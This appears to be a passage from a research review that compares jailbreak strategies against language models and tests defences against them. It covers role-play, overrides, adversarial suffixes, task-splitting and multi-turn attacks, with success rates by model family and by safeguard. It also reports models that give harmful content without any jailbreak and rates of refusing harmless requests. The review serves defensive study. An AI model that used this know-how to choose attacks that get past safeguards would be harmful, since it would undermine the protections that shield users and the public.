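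The same combination of template and suffix that Security Cube calls LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success rate in the study, 87%. That rate fell to 0% when the researchers screened incoming prompts with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. The role-play prompt, which had averaged 62% over all nine models, also fell to 0%, and plain suffixes fell from 57% to 12%. PAIR, whose prompts are more varied and read more like ordinary text, fell only from 64% to 56%. A method's success rate on unprotected models is therefore a poor guide to how well it works when a filter is added.

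### Why the rankings disagree

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new treatment is better. The four studies differ in their standards of success, requests, judges and conditions for the attacker.

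Studies differ in how many attempts they allow. Niloy and Rahaman allowed one response per prompt, and Security Cube allowed conversations of up to 20 turns. Chu and colleagues allowed up to 50 changes to a prompt, or 500 search steps for a suffix. A test on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In their main experiment, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but rewriting could draw up to 25 responses per request and fiction only one. When they allowed both methods up to five responses, fiction won by 50 points. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

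They then asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, at an ordinary temperature setting. According to the model judge, half the requests succeeded at least once. None of the eight attacks had done better than 30% on that model, although they all had far fewer attempts. Under the refusal-phrase rule, the rate was 100%, but some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

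Retrying also helps some methods more than others. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes, scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The maximum is 0.5, when half the attempts succeed. ReNeLLM averaged 0.44, so a second try would often have changed the result, while LLM-Adaptive averaged 0.03. The paper calls a low value stability, but a method can get a low value by consistently failing as well as by consistently succeeding.

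Access to the target model matters more for suffixes than for the other strategies. When Chu and colleagues ran the suffix search separately on each of the four open models other than Vicuna, it succeeded on 50% of questions. Suffixes made on Vicuna and copied to the same four models succeeded on 32%, slightly less than the 37% for direct requests. On GPT-4, copied suffixes succeeded on 36%, compared with 38% for direct requests. Suffixes were therefore one of the better strategies only when the search was run on the target model.

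The choice of models probably explains why role-play averaged 62% in one study and 14% in another. The studies got fairly similar results on the two models they share. On Llama 3 8B, role-play scored 0% in the ACL study and 2% in the seven-model study, and on Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0% and 6%. The 62% average comes from models such as Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, where role-play succeeded at least 99% of the time on each model.

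An update to a model can change how the strategies rank, even when the model's name stays the same. Chu and colleagues retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. When OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-3.5 in February, the success rate of the human-written prompts dropped sharply, while PAIR's held up.

Finally, automated searches have an advantage over fixed prompts that has little to do with strategy. A search adapts its prompt to each request, and many searches use a judge to decide when to stop. If researchers score the results with the same judge, the search has in effect already selected prompts that score well. Fixed prompts can also benefit from selection if they come from a public collection, unlike prompts that researchers write for an experiment. The role-play and override prompts in the ACL study were the three with the most votes on a website for sharing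 jailbreaks, so they represent the best of their kind, but they are probably also the most familiar to the companies training models.

### Cost and skill

Role-play and overrides need almost no skill, since a user only copies a prompt and adds a question. Chu and colleagues count the time needed as zero, which leaves out the time someone spent writing the prompt. AIM is longer than a typical question, at about 380 tokens compared with 15, but it still takes little compute to run.

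A suffix search is much more demanding because the attacker needs the model's weights, a powerful graphics processor and the ability to run research software. In the same study, searching for suffixes for all 160 questions took an average of 36 hours per model, or about 13 minutes per question. It was the slowest of the ten methods timed and took about three times as long as PAIR. An attacker can avoid the search by copying a finished suffix, but copied suffixes did badly.

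Xu and colleagues counted the tokens each method used on Llama 3 8B, including those used by the target and by any model helping the attacker. Dividing the average token count by the success rate on the same model gives a rough number of tokens per success.

| Method | Tokens per request | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as computer code (CodeAttacker) | 900 | 58% | 1,500 |
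| Disguised request in a harmless task (ReNeLLM) | 5,700 | 66% | 8,600 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 13,800 | 39% | 35,000 |
| Altered copies of shared jailbreaks (GPTFuzzer) | 16,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| Multi-turn conversation (ActorBreaker) | 81,800 | 68% | 120,000 |
| Rewriting by an attacking model (PAIR) | 74,200 | 37% | 200,000 |
| Written template with a suffix (LLM-Adaptive) | 444,000 | 97% | 460,000 |

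The method with the highest success rate on this model used about 300 times as many tokens per success as the most efficient one. That would not stop a determined attacker, since a few hundred thousand tokens on a small open model cost very little. A bigger obstacle is that suffix search requires model weights and technical skill. Framing requires neither, so it is the more practical threat to a closed chatbot, even where a suffix search would score higher on an open one.

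### Toxic speech and dangerous help

Most of these results concern help with dangerous tasks. Niloy and Rahaman left out hate speech, and Security Cube gives no success rates by type of request. When Chu and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 AdvBench requests, only 11 concerned hate or harassment, so the three-judge experiment probably provides little evidence about toxic speech either.

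The ACL study's results by category allow a small comparison. The next table separates the 10 questions on hate, unfairness and harassment from 40 questions seeking dangerous help, which cover malicious software, physical harm, terrorism and illegal activities. It leaves out the mild categories that raised the overall baseline, and it splits the models into two groups because their results differed so much.

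| Questions | Models | Direct | Role-play | Override | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Vicuna, ChatGLM3 | 5% | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Hate and harassment | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Dangerous help | Vicuna, ChatGLM3 | 18% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| Dangerous help | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 33% |

For both kinds of question, role-play had the largest effect of the three strategies on Vicuna and ChatGLM3, while only the suffix worked on the Llama models. The results depended far more on the type of model than on the type of harm. The test gave the suffix a large advantage, because the researchers searched for a new suffix for every question on every model but reused the same role-play prompt.

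Among these studies, this is the only direct comparison of the three strategies for toxic speech. It uses only ten questions, so there is very little data for each model. The judge checked whether a response gave the user what they asked for, not how hostile it was, so a calm argument for discrimination would count the same as a page of slurs. The persona experiments by Deshpande and colleagues measured hostility directly and found large effects, but they did not test suffixes or other framings. It is therefore unknown whether a suffix makes a model's language more toxic than a nasty persona does.

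The evidence on dangerous help is better, and it favours framing when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. In one study, hypothetical framing beat role-play on all seven models. In another, fiction and persuasion both beat the suffix, according to the judge that seems most reliable. An attacker with access to the weights may do better with a suffix on some models, as the Llama results show.

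No study has compared all three strategies in isolation. The AIM prompt sets its character inside a hypothetical story, so its success can't be attributed to role-play alone. The three-judge experiment includes fiction, persuasion and a suffix but not plain role-play, and the seven-model study includes role-play and framing but no suffix. None of the four studies compares the strategies with matched controls and equal numbers of attempts, and none includes the leading closed models of late 2026.

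## How do model families and generations differ?

Recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic have resisted most jailbreaks that worked on older or open-weight models. But a new version is not always more cautious than the one it replaces, and the ranking of models depends on the kind of test.

### Ten models in Security Cube

Xu and colleagues ran the same 13 methods on every model, so their benchmark can be used to compare models as well as methods. The table gives each model's average rate across the 13 methods and the rate for the method that worked best on that model.

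| Model | Year | Weights | Average success | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | Closed | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Closed | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Closed | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Open | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | Open | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Closed | 59.2% | 95.0% |
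| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Open | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Open | 61.8% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Open | 61.9% | 91.0% |

The paper's text gives a rate of about 17% for both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its table lists 23.2% for Claude, and the 13 individual rates support the table's figure. Claude's rate was therefore about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

The last column matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. By that measure even the best models did badly, and they were vulnerable to different methods. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude and 27% to Gemini. GPTFuzzer, which alters jailbreaks that people have shared, succeeded on 1% of requests to Claude and 64% to Gemini.

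Qwen2.5-Max's average is probably too low. It includes two rates of 0%, but both were above zero when the researchers repeated the test with new requests. Using the later rates would raise the average to about 46%.

Xu and colleagues describe models from 2025 onward as much more robust than earlier ones. The release dates fit this poorly, since o1-mini came out in 2024 and Qwen3-235B, which ranks near the bottom, came out in 2025. The developer is not a reliable guide either. Alibaba made all three Qwen models, whose averages range from 35% to 62%, and hostile personas had very different effects on the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested.

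All ten models are now old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released several newer generations, and most of the published evidence about these newer models comes from the companies themselves.

### What the developers report about newer models

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both with no system prompt and with the system prompt from its chatbot site, claude.ai. It also counted refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

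| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about 1.7 times as often as its predecessor, Fable 5. Illegal drugs account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Fable 5.1 typically refused the explicit request, then gave related practical detail presented as harm reduction. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. With the claude.ai system prompt, the difference between the two Fable models disappears.

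These figures come from direct requests, so they describe a baseline. The card's adversarial tests mostly concern cyberattacks and include the filters around the model. In one, an automated attacker could send up to 400 messages and rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it, and Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did end up with a working exploit after splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for two, both dual-use.

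In an automated audit reported in the card, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which bears directly on instruction framing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model without its filters. The first test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat those earlier models. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement between generations, since a new model with as many weaknesses, but different ones, would also have scored better. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This shows that Astra had not merely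 learned to recognise particular attacks, but it does not make the comparison with earlier models fair.

The card's second test is better evidence because the attackers held conversations with each model and adapted to its answers, so they could look for that model's own weak points. Astra still did better than its predecessors. In OpenAI's own tests in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or the system, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. Overrides were already the weakest strategy in the comparison of seven open models.

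Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) focuses on severe misuse, with separate assessments for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes outside testing. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from the previous generation, reports its scores for everyday content as percentage-point changes. These scores come from automated tests, not from people trying to break the model. They show whether a model improved, but not how often it gives harmful answers.

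This evidence doesn't support ranking the three companies, because each chose its own requests, wrote its own definition of a harmful answer and used its own graders. The units also differ, since Anthropic's single-message test counts individual responses, while OpenAI's conversation test gives the model credit only if it withstands every attack in a series. A model that gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time would score about 95% on the first measure but, if its failures were independent, only 58% on the second with ten attacks per series.

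Comparing scores across one company's successive cards is also unreliable. OpenAI warns that its tests, policies and graders change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Anthropic's figures for its older models have shifted for similar reasons. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as high-risk, so outside researchers who send it thousands of jailbreaks may be flagged and see more refusals than most users would.

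### When no jailbreak is needed

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, asked recent models to write persuasive material on harmful topics, such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT and Claude models had improved and now complied with almost no requests on the extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the evaluation, without any jailbreak.

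The result shows that a study without a baseline can badly mislead readers. Suppose a model answers 97% of direct requests and 97% of the same requests inside a role-play prompt. If a study reported only the second figure, role-play would look like a very effective attack, even though it had no effect. The model would look immune to role-play if the study reported only the difference of zero points, because readers wouldn't know that it already answered almost every direct request. For a model that refuses nearly every direct request, the success rate and the difference are almost the same, so the missing baseline often goes unnoticed.

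Gemini models are lax about some requests but not all. When Jordan asked for negative opinions about types of institution, Gemini 3 Flash complied about half as often as Claude Opus 5. A company's models can be strict about one kind of request and permissive about another, so the subject of a test may determine which company's models look stricter.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

The ranking of models also depends on whether the attacker can send more than one message. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks within longer conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The table shows nine of the 15.

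| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
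| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded more often against Nova 2 Lite than against most of the 15 models, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded least often against it. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts better than Nova 2 Lite did, but was far worse at resisting attacks in conversation. Someone choosing a model on the single-prompt results would have been badly misled about how well it resists a persistent user.

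However, the changes don't measure the effect of extra messages alone. An attacker who can continue a conversation should do at least as well as one limited to a single message, yet all three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation. The two tests must also differ in other ways, most likely in how hard the attacks were. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, and they took the verdict on each attack from Cisco's existing data without rechecking it.

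Small differences between models are also weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in conversation than the older Opus 4.5 (16.2% against 11.2%), but each model faced fewer than 500 attacks, several of them from the same conversation, so chance could account for much of that gap.

The study offers good evidence that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over the models, the five conversation strategies had similar success rates, from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. But within each strategy, the success rates of the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Toxic output was also no harder to obtain than dangerous help. In the single-prompt test, hate speech had the highest success rate of any content type, 27.5%, followed by profanity at 26.5%.

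Cisco tested models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested the finished products Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers' prompts triggered the safeguards of all four platforms and that the testers then got past them.

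### What might explain the differences?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the better models did well because they reason about safety rules before answering, went through extensive adversarial testing before release and have several layers of safeguards. They did not test these ideas, and the companies differ in so many ways that comparing finished models can't show whether these explanations are right. A few experiments change one thing at a time, which makes them more useful.

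Size alone seems to offer no protection. In Security Cube, Mistral 7B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average. In one family that Cisco tested, the smaller models did better. Attacks in conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, but only 12.2% against its Mini version and 12.6% against Nano. These results fit the prediction by Wei and colleagues that scaling up would not solve the problem, although the smaller models may have done better simply because they failed to follow long, indirect conversations.

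The evidence that reasoning makes a model safer is stronger. Cisco treats the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast as one model with a single setting changed. Turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% in conversation, and from 34.2% to 24.0% on single prompts. If the two versions are otherwise identical, this is the cleanest comparison available for any of the proposed causes. But Grok with reasoning still had the third-highest rate of the 15 models in conversation. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect what a user is doing, but whether it then refuses depends on its training.

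That training includes the fine-tuning objective, the quantity that an algorithm tries to improve when a developer trains a model further. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless material, such as mathematics problems and legal questions, using six different objectives, and then tested them with DAN, role-play and three other jailbreaks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, safety depended mainly on the model family and little on the objective. After several hundred thousand tokens, the objective made more difference. Vulnerability rose fastest when the model learned to reproduce good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer one answer to another, and much more slowly under ORPO, which combines the two. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training with ORPO, the jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 8.7% of the time, but the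 model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour so that the model associates it with being asked, the jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

The paper's averages over all training lengths are less clear-cut. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.5%, lower than inoculation prompting at 10.1%. In the other three subjects, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. ORPO also showed the model unsafe answers to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning did not, so the objective was not quite the only difference. The experiment started from models that already had safety training, so its results are better evidence of what happens when a business customises a model than of why Claude and Mistral differ.

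System prompts can greatly change a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, even when nobody wrote them with safety in mind. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven open-weight models with no system prompt, then reused them after giving each model one of five personality descriptions. One attack, a written template with a suffix, succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B by default and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious character. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the descriptions. Direct requests did not succeed under any description.

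No personality was safe or unsafe in itself. The conscientious character that added 56 points with the template and suffix added four points with a second attack on the same model, and none with a third. Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one description made the attack more successful than it was by default. Chance alone would produce about the same count. If the six conditions had come out in random order, at least one of the five descriptions would have beaten the default in about five-sixths of the combinations, or 17 or 18 out of 21. The count is therefore no evidence that personality prompts weaken models on the whole. The size of the changes in attack success matters more, because it means that a ranking of models tested without added prompts may not hold for the products built on them. A prompt written for safety can also make a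 model safer, as it did for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, and Anthropic reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 5.

Attacks succeed more often on open-weight models, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the open weights. The five open models in Security Cube averaged a 57% success rate and the five closed ones 32%. Exposed token probabilities can't be the main reason, because leaving out LLM-Adaptive, the method that depends most on them, only narrows the gap from 25 points to 21. The closed models may also have had filters, and their developers may have spent more on safety training. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5, an older closed model, than on the open Llama 3 8B. These figures don't cover attacks that modify the weights themselves. Arditi and colleagues showed that anyone who has the weights can remove much of a model's ability to refuse, and then needs no special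 prompt.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

Success rates also miss a difference in the quality of the answers. Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which offered some reassurance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether this still holds for stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions from five tests of biology and scientific reasoning, with and without 28 jailbreaks. They measured:

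relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third of it. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, by 33.1% on average, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort by only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the weaker models often failed to decode the question. Role-play and other readable prompts reduced accuracy much less. Their effect dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% for the stronger models. An adversarial suffix barely reduced accuracy in any of the models.

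A newer model may comply with jailbreaks less often but cause more harm when it does. If a jailbreak's success rate halves from one generation to the next, the danger does not necessarily halve, because the newer model has more knowledge and its harmful answers may be more accurate.

The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 12.0% on the test that relied most on recall and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. Multiple-choice questions probably understate the loss, because even a badly impaired model gets some answers right by guessing. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a longer agentic task to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

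## Which safeguards work against which strategy?

No safeguard in recent trials stopped every strategy. Filters that use a model's internal activations blocked the widest range of attacks, while a reminder in the system prompt worked well on some models and barely at all on others. Few trials properly measured how many harmless requests a safeguard refuses, although these refusals are often the main argument against using it.

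### What each safeguard should stop

A safeguard can act on the prompt, the model or the answer. The risks in the last column of the table follow from how each safeguard works, and most have not been measured.

| Safeguard | Strategy it should stop | Harmless requests most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text | Adversarial suffixes, because they look like gibberish | Code, misspelt text and less common languages |
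| Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it | Adversarial suffixes, because they depend on exact tokens | Proofreading and other requests about exact wording |
| Reminder in the system prompt | Role-play and overrides, because it restates the rules they try to displace | Fiction with violent or hateful characters |
| Classifier on the prompt and the answer | All three strategies, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it | Dark fiction, and quotation or discussion of hate speech |
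| Safety training beyond the opening tokens | Adversarial suffixes, because they mainly force the opening | Long answers on sensitive subjects, which the model may abandon midway |
| Training to reason about the rules | Role-play and framing, because the model can consider whether the story changes the request | Unusual requests with an innocent explanation |

A perplexity filter scores a prompt by how badly a language model predicts its tokens. For a prompt of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

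perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity filter can easily detect a gibberish suffix. If every token of a 15-token request has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and adding 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each raises it to about 94. The filter misses role-play and persuasion because they use ordinary sentences, which keep perplexity low. Paraphrasing the prompt should destroy a suffix, but a faithful paraphrase of a role-play prompt still describes the role.

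In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, extending safety training beyond the opening tokens of a response weakened adversarial suffixes but did not stop them. The evidence for training models to reason about rules is less direct. Xu and colleagues list o1-mini as a model trained this way, but they also list filters among its safeguards, so its results can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In their benchmark, it complied with 10% of persuasive requests, 68.5% of requests disguised as harmless tasks, and none that combined a template with a suffix.

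### Four simple defences on two small models

After comparing strategies, Niloy and Rahaman ran a small trial of defences. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the same 20 prompts, ten using role-play and ten using obfuscation. One defence was a reminder to refuse harmful requests whatever role, story or code surrounded them. Another was paraphrasing, in which each model rewrote the prompt before answering it.

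| Defence | Success rate, Mistral 7B | Success rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |
| "Perplexity filter" | 50% | 45% |

The reminder worked best, cutting the number of successful prompts from ten to two on Mistral and from nine to one on Llama. Paraphrasing worked equally well on Llama, but on Mistral successes rose from ten to twelve, which could easily be chance. The results are not split by strategy, so they don't show whether the reminder stopped role-play, obfuscation or both.

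The scoring is also a problem because Niloy and Rahaman used only their refusal-phrase rule for this trial. That rule missed many of Llama 3.1's refusals in the main experiment, and it counts many confused answers as successes. If the reminder merely led the model to refuse in words the rule recognizes, the measured success rate could have fallen even though the model refused no more often.

The "perplexity filter" had zero effect in the trial, but the program only looked for special characters, non-Latin letters and signs of encoding. Because it did not calculate perplexity, and the trial included no adversarial suffixes, the result is not evidence against perplexity filters. Xu and colleagues included a true perplexity filter in their survey of defences but did not test it.

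The keyword filter, paraphrasing and the character filter blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate of wrongly blocked prompts could still be as high as one in four. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often models refused harmless prompts under the reminder, their most effective defence. Paraphrasing raised the average response time on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds.

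### Five defences in Security Cube

Xu and colleagues tested five defences against all 13 of their attack methods. If α is a method's success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it, they measured:

reduction = (α − α_d) / α

The defences were a reminder, Llama Guard, a filter called Hidden State Guard that examines the model's activations before it answers, a second model called Aligner that rewrites answers, and CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model itself. Each table cell gives the figure for Mistral 7B first, then the figure for Llama 3 8B.

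| Defence | Persuasion | Altered copies of shared jailbreaks | Template with a suffix | Multi-turn conversation | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1% / 94% | 70% / 93% | 16% / 96% | 15% / 62% | 31% / 91% |
| Llama Guard | 33% / 36% | 98% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 21% / 52% | 69% / 58% |
| Hidden State Guard | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 32% / 46% | 88% / 92% |
| Aligner | 2% / 33% | 85% / 72% | 98% / 99% | 65% / 2% | 45% / 39% |
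| CircuitBreaker | 68% / 96% | 97% / 87% | 90% / 90% | 63% / 24% | 71% / 77% |

The reminder's effect depended heavily on the model. Against the template with a suffix, it would cut the success rate on Llama from 97% to under 4%, but on Mistral only from 91% to about 76%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which gives a reminder less training to draw on. The reminder did much worse on Mistral here than in the 20-prompt trial, possibly because the attacks differed. Its effect on Mistral ranged from nothing against two obfuscation methods to 78% against translation into less common languages.

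Llama Guard stopped almost all the attacks built from fixed templates but only about a third of the persuasive ones. Text classifiers seem to be best at catching prompts that look like known jailbreaks, as Chu and colleagues' tests of Prompt Guard also suggested.

Hidden State Guard did not have this trouble with persuasion. That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's activations still marked most successful persuasive prompts as harmful. The filter did badly only against multi-turn conversation and less common languages. Xu and colleagues caution that researchers still need to test such defences against attackers who know about them.

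The safeguards varied widely in how many tokens and how much time they added. CircuitBreaker added no tokens and about 0.2 seconds. The reminder added 87 tokens according to the paper's table, though its text gives a figure below 50. Llama Guard added 636 tokens and 0.8 seconds, and Hidden State Guard added 298 tokens and 3.2 seconds. Aligner added by far the most, with 2,279 tokens and nearly 30 seconds.

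Xu and colleagues tested whether the defences made the Llama model less useful by asking it questions on logic, mathematics and American football. The reminder and the two filters made little or no difference, CircuitBreaker lowered accuracy slightly, and Aligner lowered it more because it sometimes spoiled correct answers. None of these questions resembles a harmful request, so the test provides almost no information about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as a crime novelist's request for help with a plot.

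### One defence against roles, suffixes and ciphers

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested a single defence on role-play, suffixes and encoded requests, and also measured over-refusal. Their method monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attention on token *i* out of *K* tokens, the spread is:

*H* = −(1 / log *K*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

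*H* is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. The software first averages *H* over the last part of the prompt, which gives a baseline for that request. As the model writes, the software checks whether attention has become more diffuse than the baseline by more than a small margin. It rescales these differences and smooths them over time into a signal *C* between 0 and 1, then multiplies the change that one layer makes to the activations by:

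ω = max(−1, 1 − β*C*)

The constant β sets the strength of the intervention. If β is 2, a signal of 0.1 gives ω = 0.8, which slightly weakens the layer's change. A signal of 0.75 gives ω = −0.5, which reverses the change and halves its size. The method needs no refusal direction and no extra training.

The table gives attack success rates without and with the defence. The role-play prompt is AIM. The last column gives the average refusal rate on two sets of harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

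| Model | Role-play | Suffix | Cipher | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 11% | 40% → 0% | 100% → 1% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 100% → 3% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% → 17% | 10% → 8% | 100% → 0% | 13.7% → 6.8% |

TERM's main advantage is that it works against a wider range of attacks. On Llama 3.1, four of the seven rival methods stopped the role-play prompt completely and TERM did not, but two of those four let through at least 90% of the cipher attacks.

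However, the improvement on ciphers could be partly an artefact of how the models were tested or scored. Without any defence, the three models in the table failed on every encoded request, whereas nine other models in the same paper resisted 91% to 99% of them. One of the nine has only 0.6 billion weights and probably resisted because it couldn't read the cipher. A gap this large suggests that the scoring or setup may have differed between the two experiments.

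The reduction in over-refusal did not carry over to every model either. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.7% to 11.7% on Gemma 3 4B and from 2.9% to 7.4% on Qwen3 14B. The comparison with the prompt's own baseline was essential. When Dang and colleagues removed it, Llama 3.1 refused 77.8% of harmless requests.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. The defended Llama 3.1 ran at 94% of its normal speed, and the defended models scored about the same as the undefended ones on a test of general instruction-following. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attacks adapted to the defence to future work.

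### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the most thoroughly tested filters on a commercial model. The company writes rules about what is allowed, has a model generate examples from those rules, and trains classifiers on the examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

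Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next version, which works in two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads activations the guarded model has already computed, checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate language model reads the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

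In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 5.5% of exchanges reached the second stage, so the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

To test the classifiers, Anthropic paid people to try to bypass them and get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a serious weakness when a single attack produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

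| System | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (older system = 100) |
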